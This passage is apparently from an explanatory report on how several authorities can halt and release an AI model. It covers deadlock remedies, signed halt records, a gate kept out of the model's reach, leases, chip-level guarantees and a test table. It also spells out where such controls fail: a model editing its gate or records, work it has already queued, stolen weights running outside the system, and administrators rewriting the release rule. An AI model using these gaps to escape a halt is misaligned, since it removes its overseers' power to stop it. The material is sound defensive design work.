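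Instead of lowering the number of approvals required, a designer can keep a strict rule and add a remedy for deadlock. But every remedy lets through some dangerous models that the strict rule would have stopped.

| Remedy | Deadlocks it can break | Safety it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The halt expires unless renewed | All of them | A dangerous model can return because an official missed a date |
| Named deputies | Absent authorities, some silence | The deputy may know less about the fault |
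| Silence counts as approval | Silence, absent authorities | Nobody may have looked at the model |
| Limited test operation | Evidence that requires running the model | A dangerous model runs for a while, under restrictions |
| Appeal to a higher body | Circular waiting, contradictory conditions, silence | The higher body may overrule the authority that knows most |
| Court review | Silence, unlawful conditions | A judge may end a halt on legal grounds while the model is still dangerous |

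### Deputies and silence

If each of the seven authorities names a deputy who is also unreachable 5% of the time, and all absences are independent, the chance that unanimous release is stuck falls from 30% to 1.7%. But a deputy in the same building is often unreachable for the same reason. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from events that close the whole office, the chance falls only to about 14%. A deputy who works elsewhere is better, though they may know less about the case. A company might also delay its application for release until the authority's expert is on holiday and a more lenient deputy is in charge.

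*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out detailed rules for deputies. When an AI agent needs a human decision, the software freezes the work and contacts the first person on an ordered list. Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds, and when it runs out the software must notify the next person within 30 seconds. The software accepts decisions only from people on the list and checks their digital signatures. Regulators would need time limits of days or weeks, but they could use the same structure.

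The operator must choose in advance what happens when someone does not answer, so that nobody can pick a convenient result after the deadline. The software may pass the question on, suspend the work, end it or approve the action automatically. Sato bars automatic approval for actions that the operator has classed as high-value, and the software must refuse to load any settings that allow it. If everyone on the list fails to answer, the software can only suspend or end the work, and it suspends by default. Somebody then has to resolve the suspension by hand. The draft does not specify how, so the deadlock may just move to that step.

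Sato also addresses people who approve requests without thinking. In one illustration, an employee approves 40 requests in a row, and the time spent on each falls from 45 seconds to under 3. The software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. A deputy who inherits a backlog of overdue releases might well approve them just as hastily.

Treating silence as approval is the most dangerous default, and the risk rises with how often authorities fail to answer. Suppose three authorities with the usual error rates must all agree to a release, and each fails to answer 5% of the time. If silence counts as refusal, they release 0.09% of dangerous models and keep 56% of safe ones off. If it counts as approval, they release 0.3% of dangerous models and keep 47% of safe ones off. If each fails to answer 30% of the time, counting silence as approval releases 5% of dangerous models. Dropping a silent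 authority from the list has almost the same effect, because the others then decide without it.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date deals with every cause of deadlock at once, since the halt ends even if all the authorities have vanished. Its effect on the authorities' power depends on who may renew the halt. Suppose A, B and C must all agree to a release, a halt lasts 90 days, and only C wants to keep it:

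- If C alone can renew, C keeps its veto and has some paperwork every 90 days.
- If renewal needs two of the three, C's veto becomes a delay of at most 90 days. A and B don't have to answer C's objections, because they can simply wait.
- If renewal needs all three, any one of them can end the halt by declining to renew it. This is the same as any-one release, which lets far more dangerous models through than unanimity does.

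Waiting for a halt to expire may also be cheaper for the company than repairing the model at once. Suppose the company loses $2 million for each day that the model is off, a repair costs $50 million, and the repair and review together take 90 days. Repairing at once costs $230 million. Waiting for a 90-day halt to expire costs $180 million, plus another $230 million if the authorities renew it and the company then has to make the repair. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of renewal is below about 22%. With a 45-day halt, like the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act, waiting is cheaper on average if that chance is below about 61%. With a 180-day halt, waiting is always more expensive, because it costs $360 million even without a renewal.

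A halt should therefore last longer than a repair and review usually take, and the company should be able to apply for release before the halt ends. Requiring authorities to give reasons for each renewal would discourage them from renewing out of habit. Even so, a company that expects a friendlier government next year has a reason to wait for it.

### Testing a halted system, and the absent worker's lock

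The federal lockout standard requires each worker to put a personal lock on a machine under repair. Sometimes workers can't tell whether a repair has worked without running the machine, so the standard lets them take the locks off for a test, provided that they first clear away the tools and get everyone out of the way. Afterwards they cut the power and put the locks back. Aviation regulators similarly allow test flights of grounded aircraft. Pilots flew certification tests on the 737 MAX in mid-2020, while it was still barred from carrying passengers.

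A halt on an AI model could likewise allow tests on isolated computers under an authority's supervision and resume automatically afterwards. These tests wouldn't provide a record from real users, so an authority that insists on one has to allow some users back. They could also take longer. In the earlier staged release, 33 days without an incident were enough to justify the next step. If incidents were a tenth as common in isolated tests as among real users, reaching the same confidence would take about 330 days.

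A machine can also stay locked because the worker who locked it has gone home. Normally only that worker may remove the lock, but paragraph (e)(3) of 29 CFR 1910.147 lets the employer have it removed when the worker is unavailable, provided the employer has a written procedure for this and has trained people to follow it. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is off, and make sure the worker knows before starting work there again.

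A release rule could copy most of this procedure. Before anyone lifts an absent authority's halt, somebody would have to confirm that the authority is unavailable, try to contact it, and inform its successor. But absence is a better reason to remove a worker's lock than to lift a halt. The lock protects the worker while they are inside the machine, so that danger is gone once the employer knows they have left the building. Confirming that a regulator has closed doesn't show whether the model it halted is safe. Whoever acts in the regulator's place has to re-examine the reasons for the halt, and should not be the company that wants its model back.

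### Removing a name from the UN sanctions list

The United Nations faced this kind of deadlock with its ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list, which subjects people and organisations to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. A committee with the same 15 members as the Security Council manages the list and decides by consensus. Until 2011, one member could therefore keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal, much as one authority can keep a model halted when release must be unanimous.

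In 2009, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to be removed from the list. At first the Ombudsperson only gave the committee better information, and one member could still block a removal. Since Resolution 1989 of June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after a set period unless all the committee members agree to keep them or one member has the question sent to the Council.

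The current version is resolution 2734. United Nations (2024) records that the Council adopted it with 14 votes in favour and Russia abstaining, and the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) still named it as the basis for the sanctions this August. The text from the UN Security Council (2024) sets a limit for each step:

| Step | Time allowed |
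|---|---|
| The Ombudsperson collects information from governments | 4 months, plus up to 2 more |
| The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and writes a report | 2 months, plus up to 2 more |
| The committee considers the report | 30 days |
| After a recommendation to delist, the sanctions end unless all members agree to keep them | 60 days |
| The Security Council decides, if a member asks for this | 60 days |

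If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, the sanctions stay. A member can still propose removal, but the old consensus rule then applies.

The time limits stop governments from blocking a petition by ignoring it. Malanjum (2024) reports in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* that seven governments had not replied to requests for information in two cases completed over the previous six months. One petitioner came off the list anyway, and the other stayed on it.

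The Ombudsperson also considers whether the listing is justified at the time of the review, not whether the original decision was right. This suits a person whose circumstances have changed. It would also suit a company that has repaired its model, whereas the petition procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act does not. The Ombudsperson returns repeat requests that contain no relevant new information, which prevents endless reviews of the same case.

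By 26 September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases that went through the whole process, granting 71 requests and denying 31. The granted requests took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. Six and a half years earlier, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported that the committee had granted 57 of 74 requests. The committee therefore granted 14 of the 28 requests it decided in between, or 50%, down from 77%. Perhaps the people with the strongest cases applied first. The totals don't separate removals that every member supported from those that took effect because members disagreed, so they don't show how many deadlocks the reversal broke.

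The process is slow even when it works. The man who came off the list in 2024 waited 14 months after his petition went to the committee. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 21 June, and he was removed on 23 August, about when the 60 days ran out. For the man who stayed on the list, the committee decided on the day of the presentation.

The reversal makes the committee stage much less safe. Suppose each of the 15 members independently favours removing a dangerous person 10% of the time. All 15 would then agree to keep the sanctions in 21% of cases, so 79% of dangerous people would come off the list. If the Ombudsperson also makes this mistake 10% of the time, the whole procedure would release about 8% of them. Real members share intelligence and can refer a case to the Council, so the true figure is probably much lower. But the Ombudsperson provides nearly all the protection in this calculation,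 so a country copying the procedure for AI would need a reviewer who is expert and hard to pressure.

It would also need a plan for the reviewer's absence. The Ombudsperson's post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and the Office submitted no full reports to the committee in the period covered by its February 2018 report. There is still no deputy, which Malanjum calls a concern for the independence of the staff. He adds that the UN's cash shortage has delayed translations and made interviews hard to plan. The Office had received no new petitions in six months, and he thinks the low number may be partly because listed people don't know the Office exists. The mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

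### Appeals and courts

When authorities disagree and none outranks the others, the obvious remedy is an appeal to a higher body. The European Commission, for example, can end a national halt. The higher body can also choose between contradictory conditions for release, a problem that appointing deputies or setting deadlines does not solve. However, a company that expects to win on appeal has little reason to satisfy the original authority, and it needs to lobby only one office.

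Higher bodies can also deadlock. The UN procedure gives the Security Council 60 days to decide a case that a member refers to it, but doesn't specify what happens if the Council fails to decide. On one reading, the sanctions stay in force until the Council decides. A permanent member might then refer a case and veto the removal, regaining its old power to block removals. A release rule needs a last step that cannot end in deadlock, such as a decision that a single official must make by a given date.

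Courts are slower, and they usually judge whether an order is lawful, not whether a model is safe. They are most useful when an authority fails to decide. American courts can order a federal agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, though they generally can't tell it what to decide. This suits a release rule quite well, because the judge ends the deadlock and leaves the technical question to the agency.

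Court rulings can also push authorities to create a process for reviewing their restrictions. The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure that froze his assets, largely because he had had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The court could not take him off the UN list, but such rulings were one reason the Security Council created an Ombudsperson the next year to review requests for removal. The UN sanctions committee removed his name in 2012, after such a review. A national court that cancelled a domestic halt on an AI model would likewise leave foreign halts in place.

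### Should a halted system stay halted?

People who design controls for AI agents mostly want a stopped system to stay stopped until somebody approves a restart. Sato makes suspension the default when nobody answers, and Fernandez's software never acts when it can't establish its authority. The main argument is that silence is not evidence about the model, so if the probability of danger was 4.3% when the halt began, it is still 4.3% after a year in which nobody looked. The company also has far more reason than anyone else to keep pressing for a decision, so it makes sense for the company to bear the burden of getting one. And a wrongful release may be impossible to undo if the model can copy itself elsewhere.

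The first objection is that authorities often impose halts within hours, on one side's evidence. Malanjum makes this point about sanctions: people are not heard before they are listed, so once they have answered, governments should have to defend the listing with more than the original summary. An authority also loses nothing by staying silent, while each day of delay harms the company and its customers. If the model helps run a hospital or a power grid, keeping it off may not be the safe choice.

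Much of the disagreement is about how good the evidence for a typical halt is. Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and any one of five authorities can halt it. With the error rates from the earlier example, together they halt 97% of dangerous models and 23% of safe ones. If all we know about a model is that it has been halted, the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.4%. That is below the 1% threshold for running it, so on these figures the default should be release. With the more reliable alarm, the chance was 4.3%, so the model should stay off. The default could therefore depend on the type of halt, with a short expiry for precautionary halts and none for those that follow a confirmed incident.

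When an authority doesn't answer about a serious halt, the decision could pass to someone else instead of being settled by default. If authority B doesn't answer within 30 days, its deputy might get another 30, after which a named official would have to decide and publish the reasons. The model would stay off in the meantime, so nobody could get it restarted by waiting, and the company would know when a decision was due.

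## Building the rule into software and hardware, and testing it

An official appointed to settle overdue cases can end a deadlock, but the model stays off until the company's computers act on the decision. It is more dangerous for a computer to restart the model when nobody entitled to release it has agreed. To prevent that, a designer needs a separate signed record for each halt, releases that work only on the halt they name, a gate that the AI system cannot access, and a fixed behaviour for times when the records are unavailable.

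### Records, releases and the gate

Each halt's record contains an identifier, the authority, the model and the restriction level. The authority signs the record digitally, so that anyone can check who issued it and whether somebody has altered it. A release is another signed message. It names one halt by its identifier and gives the new, lower level. For separate release, the program could be as short as this:

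```
impose(halt):
    check the signature of halt.authority
    check that no stored halt has the same id
    store halt

release(r):
    find the stored halt h whose id is r.halt_id
    check the signature of h.authority on r
    check that r.level is lower than h.level
    set h.level to r.level

restriction_in_force():
    if the latest records are more than 5 minutes old:
        return 3
    return the highest level among the stored halts, or 0 if there are none
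```

If a check fails, the program ignores the message and alerts someone. The signature check in `release` would require *k* valid signatures under majority release and all *n* under unanimous release.

The level of a stored halt can only fall. An authority that wants a stricter level imposes a new halt with a new identifier. Resending an old release does nothing, because its level is no longer lower than the stored one. The program keeps a fully released halt on file at level 0. If it deleted the record, anyone with a copy of the original halt message could resend it and stop the model again. A release that arrives before its halt has no effect, so the authority has to resend it. This is inconvenient, but it errs towards keeping the model off.

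The gate is the program that enforces the result. Every request to the model and every action the model takes must pass through it. The gate should run on separate machines and under separate accounts from the model, so that the model cannot alter the gate, the records or the keys. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes a similar separation in a protocol called AIGCSEP, which keeps keys and stop commands in a part of the system that AI processes can neither read nor write to, although they may observe the results. The separation is no use if there is a way to reach the tools that bypasses the gate, as Salas found when some programs had their own credentials.

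### When the gate cannot reach the records

A gate that has lost contact with the records can't detect a newly imposed halt. Engineers often handle this with leases, which are permissions that expire unless the holder renews them. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes leases for the machines of a supercomputer that runs AI agents. Each machine renews its lease by sending a numbered message called a heartbeat. The system refuses any heartbeat whose number isn't higher than the last one used, so nobody can get a new lease by resending an old message. Whenever someone adds or removes a machine or publishes a new policy, the system starts a new epoch and cancels every lease, and all the machines must renew.

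A gate could revoke a server's lease when an authority imposes a new halt, but a disconnected server won't receive the revocation and can keep running until the lease expires. With five-minute leases, it can run for at most five minutes after a halt. However, a ten-minute failure of the record servers would turn off a safe model for about five minutes. Hour-long leases would keep the model running through that failure, but a disconnected server might then take an hour to stop after a halt.

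The designer must also choose the fallback level. The pseudocode returns level 3, which suits a model that could do great harm quickly. A hospital might reasonably prefer level 2, which keeps the model available to vetted staff but without tools.

### Rules built into AI chips

The company that wants its model back usually controls the machines that run the gate. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine putting the rules into the AI chips instead, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Each chip would have a second "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and block computations that broke the rules.

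New rules would arrive as firmware updates, firmware being the software that controls a device at the lowest level. The basic design has three parts:

- All of a small set of approvers must sign every update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the chip measures. If nobody installs a new update in time, the chip locks down.
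- When the approvers can't all agree on a new update, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

On these chips, doing nothing starts a halt, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it ends one.

Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, must all sign to add or remove a restriction. If C refuses, A and B can keep the existing rules in force but can't change them. This suits long-standing rules better than emergencies, because no approver can impose a halt alone. Aarne and Petrie accept that the approver most willing to take risks would largely set the whole system's risk tolerance, and that a larger group would agree more slowly.

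Without the option to extend, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver would use this to extract concessions, or that a state which had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips would refuse to sign to disable everyone else's. The case they give for keeping the veto is that AI development could endanger all of humanity, so perhaps it should continue only while every major party consents. They think a veto would be more workable if it covered chips for research and left the chips that run existing models under fixed baseline rules.

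If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly sign a stricter update and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this design to future research.

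### Votes among states

The main alternative to approvers is a vote, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large company might negotiate a vote for itself. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this, because the others could combine to slow down a type of chip that one country mainly uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. Each major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block an update by itself, which would in effect make it an approver, so their analysis centres on named approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc.

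They do see an argument for voting, since a large majority could restrain a state that was gathering too much power. States might agree to voting if none could predict which of them would be outvoted.

The paper's formula for the number of votes a state needs to block an update is one vote too low. It gives a minimum of *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass the update. If a state has exactly *n* − *k* votes, the others have *k* and can pass the update, so blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1. With ten votes in total and seven needed, a state with three votes loses to the other seven, and it needs four to block them. Under unanimity the formula gives zero, but blocking takes one vote. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument about what states want, but a state that relied on the formula in negotiations could end up with too few votes to block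 an update.

The complete system was only a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Security processors and tamper-resistant hardware were already in commercial use, and open projects such as OpenTitan had published designs. Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to be too weak for use between rival states, and think the enclosure in particular may need a new joint design. They also call the baseline rules technically very challenging for early versions.

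Inspectors would have to check production too. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching the compromised chip if there were only one. A thief may need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model out of the system.

### Freezing and unfreezing in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out a freeze procedure for AI agents that have different owners and work together through contracts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Software called the Guardian freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls on a task, sends more than 120 messages, or departs too far from its usual behaviour. Three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole project, although an agent with a perfect reputation is allowed six.

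In Ruan and Zhang's design, only members of an Override Panel can unfreeze an agent. They can declare a false alarm, let the agent resume with amended instructions, give the task to another agent, or end the project. The panel's quorum is five or more, but the pseudocode for unfreezing checks only that the request comes from an address authorised for the panel. That address might collect five signatures before sending the request. However, another rule bars anyone from being the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row, which suggests that one person can sometimes decide alone.

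The pseudocode also behaves like the shared switch described earlier. The Guardian can log several freezes of one agent, but the task is either frozen or not, and one approval unfreezes it. An adjudicator who had investigated only one of two alarms could therefore restart the agent. During a project-wide stop, the Guardian doesn't log new freezes, so a fault reported then would leave no separate halt in place after the stop ended.

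Ruan and Zhang deal more carefully with delay. They estimate that the ledger usually takes up to about two seconds to confirm a freeze, so a local program would stop the agent at once. If that program crashed, it would lose its record of freezes and have to reload them from the ledger before allowing any work to continue. If the ledger went down, agents would keep working while the system held back their results. After 30 minutes, everything would stop pending human review. Ruan and Zhang had not yet built the local freeze or the outage procedure, and their planned experiment uses simulated adjudicators.

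### The emergency stop in AIGCSEP

Howlett's protocol arranges authorities in a tree, with a national government at the top and states, companies, users and individual AI agents below it. Anyone in the tree can stop anything beneath them. "Suspend" pauses an agent and preserves its state, "terminate" ends its session, and "halt" stops everything immediately and prevents new copies from starting.

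After a suspension or a halt, only the authority that ordered it or a higher one can order a restart. After a termination, the operator can restart the agent, subject to any constraints that still apply. Termination is therefore easier to undo than suspension, although it sounds stricter, and a regulator that chose it might see the operator restart the agent a minute later.

The rule about a higher authority works within a single chain of command but is less clear for overlapping halts. Suppose New Jersey suspends a company's agents, and the federal government also halts them but later orders a restart. Under separate release, New Jersey's suspension would remain in force. Howlett doesn't settle this case, and the sample stop commands have no identifiers, so a restart order couldn't specify which stop it was lifting.

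| | AgentCity | AIGCSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an agent | The Guardian automatically, or the Override Panel | Any authority above it in the tree |
| Who can restart it | The Override Panel | The same authority or a higher one; the operator after a termination |
| Can one release undo two halts? | Yes, in the pseudocode | Unclear |
| Status | A research design, partly unbuilt | An individual draft |

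AIGCSEP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Howlett submitted it as an individual in June 2026, with an expiry date of 10 December. The task force has not adopted it as a standard. Howlett also leaves open how a legislature or a court would hold its key, which a release rule for several authorities has to specify. For example, each judge might have a separate key, and a majority might have to sign.

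### Messages that cross and keys that go missing

Suppose authority A signs a release of its halt, A1, at 2:00 p.m. It then learns of a second fault and signs a new halt, A2, at 2:03. The network delivers A2 first. If the release just meant "lift A's halt", the gate would lift the new halt too. Because the release names A1, A2 stands whichever message arrives first. A majority vote to release should likewise list the halts it lifts.

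Keys can fail in two ways. If A loses its key, it can't sign a release, and its halt is in deadlock until somebody issues a new key. If a thief steals the key, the thief can release the model in A's name. Splitting the key among several officials helps with both problems. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 1% chance of having it stolen, all independently:

| Shares needed to sign | Chance that A can't sign | Chance that a thief can |
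|---|---|---|
| One key, one official | 5% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

It also makes sense to use different keys for halting and releasing. An official on night duty could hold the halting key, while the releasing key stays offline and takes two people to use. Howlett requires the holders of the top keys to keep them offline and involve several people in any use. Those precautions are sensible for a release, but the same keys authorise stop commands at the top of the tree, which the precautions could delay.

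When A reports a stolen key, the halts that A signed with it should stay in force, and the gate should cancel any release signed since the theft.

### Work that continues elsewhere

The gate can stop the model without stopping work that the model has already passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller successfully cancels an agent's task, revokes its access token and confirms that its process has exited. But the agent had already put a message in another service's queue, and a worker there can still act on it.

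Zhu and Wang's solution begins with a "cut", which ends the current epoch so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can carry out an action then installs a "fence", which refuses anything that depends on the old epoch. The services also have to account for messages between them, because a message can be in transit between two queues while both are empty. The final result is that the work has stopped, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown. If a service doesn't respond, the status remains unknown however long the controller waits.

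In the tests, a late action got through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that used a cut without fences. It was blocked in two runs with both a cut and fences, in one with a restart, and in one with a leftover process. The tests were small and purpose-built, and the guarantee covers only services that have registered with the system.

Starting a new epoch at the restart would also stop old jobs from resuming without fresh approval.

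No fence can stop a copy that runs on stolen weights outside the system. AIGCSEP would exclude it from the payment and computing services that participate, but it could keep using any machines it already had.

### Who can change the rule

The most serious weakness is an administrator who can edit the release rule. If a release takes *k* approvals and an amendment takes *m*, then *m* people can lower *k* and release the model themselves, so the real threshold is the smaller of *k* and *m*.

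With the error rates used earlier, letting any two of three authorities amend a unanimity rule raises the share of dangerous models wrongly released from 0.1% to 2.8%. If one administrator can edit the rule alone, the share is 10%, assuming the administrator is as careful as an authority. An administrator who works for the company losing money on the halt may well be less careful.

Therefore, only a group that already has the power to end a halt should be able to change the rule for ending it. Under separate release, for example, B and C should not be able to amend the rule for A's standing halt unless A agrees.

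Many changes have the effect of an amendment without looking like one:

- adding an authority to the list or removing one
- replacing an authority's key
- redefining level 3 so that it switches less off
- changing the clock, the length of a lease or the fallback level
- installing a new version of the gate
- changing who may do any of these things

A simple protection is to keep each halt under the release rule that applied when the authority imposed it, unless that authority accepts the new one. The drawback is that nobody can then break a deadlock by amending the rule, so the original rule has to provide for successors and set deadlines. The rule also needs protection against amendments that make release harder. Someone who could change a two-of-three rule to a unanimous one could keep a safe model off by persuading a single authority to refuse.

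In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a release and an amendment are both updates that every approver must sign, so neither is easier than the other. They also consider rules that limit future rules, such as a ban on updates that disadvantage a particular state, but think such a ban would be difficult to write precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

AgentCity is weaker here. The Override Panel can unfreeze agents and amend the system's constitution. The standard procedure for changing settings appears to need only one adjudicator's signature. If so, a single adjudicator could raise the limit on tool calls and prevent later freezes, though this would not lift a freeze already in place. In AIGCSEP, those lower in the tree can add restrictions but can't relax the ones they inherit, a limit that doesn't apply to the holder of the top key.

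Software safeguards should keep an engineer with a password from doing what would otherwise take a vote. They can't stop a legislature from changing the law, nor should they. For example, each new version of the gate could require signatures from two people outside the company, and the servers could report a digital fingerprint of the version they are running. The servers should also block a return to an earlier version. Otherwise, Aarne and Petrie point out, an owner could prove that it had installed the new rules and then quietly go back to the old ones. An engineer with full control of the machines might still run the model on a server that has no gate. The main attraction of putting the rules into the chips is that it would prevent this.

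### Tests for the three-authority example

A reviewer can run the tests below on a copy of the system that has no real users. The tests assume separate release and five-minute leases. Unless otherwise stated, each one starts with A's halt A1 at level 3, B's halt B1 at level 2 and no halt from C.

| No. | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B releases B1 | Stays at level 3 |
| 2 | A lowers A1 to level 1 | Level 2 |
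| 3 | A releases A1, then B releases B1 | Level 2, then level 0 |
| 4 | C signs a release of A1 | The gate ignores it; level 3 |
| 5 | A releases A1 and then imposes A2 at level 3, but A2 arrives first | Level 3, with A2 and B1 standing |
| 6 | After test 5, someone sends the release of A1 again | No change |
| 7 | With no halts standing, the gate loses contact with the records | Level 0 for at most 5 minutes, then level 3 |
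| 8 | During test 7, B imposes B2 at level 2, and the connection returns | Level 2 |
| 9 | Someone switches the gate off and on again | Level 3 before the gate accepts any request |
| 10 | With no halts standing, the company loads the model, and A imposes A2 at level 3 before users connect | No user gets access |
| 11 | With no halts standing, the model queues a job at an outside service, and A then imposes A2 at level 3 | The service refuses the job; if it doesn't respond, the job's status is "unknown" |
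| 12 | A reports its key stolen, and someone uses the old key to release A1 | The gate ignores it; level 3 |
| 13 | With no halts standing, the model tries to write to the records | The attempt fails and alerts someone |
| 14 | A company administrator tries to remove A from the list, replace A's key and install an unsigned gate | All three attempts fail; level 3 |
| 15 | B and C sign an amendment to two-of-three release, then a release of A1 | A1 stands; level 3 |

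Some expected results change under other release rules. Under unanimous release, tests 2 and 3 should leave the model at level 3 until all three authorities have agreed. Under two-of-three release, the reviewer should check that B and C can lift A1 together. The reviewer should then have A impose a new halt for a new fault and check that the earlier votes don't lift it.

The company should repeat the whole list after every change to the gate, and repeat tests 13 to 15 whenever someone gains or loses administrator access.
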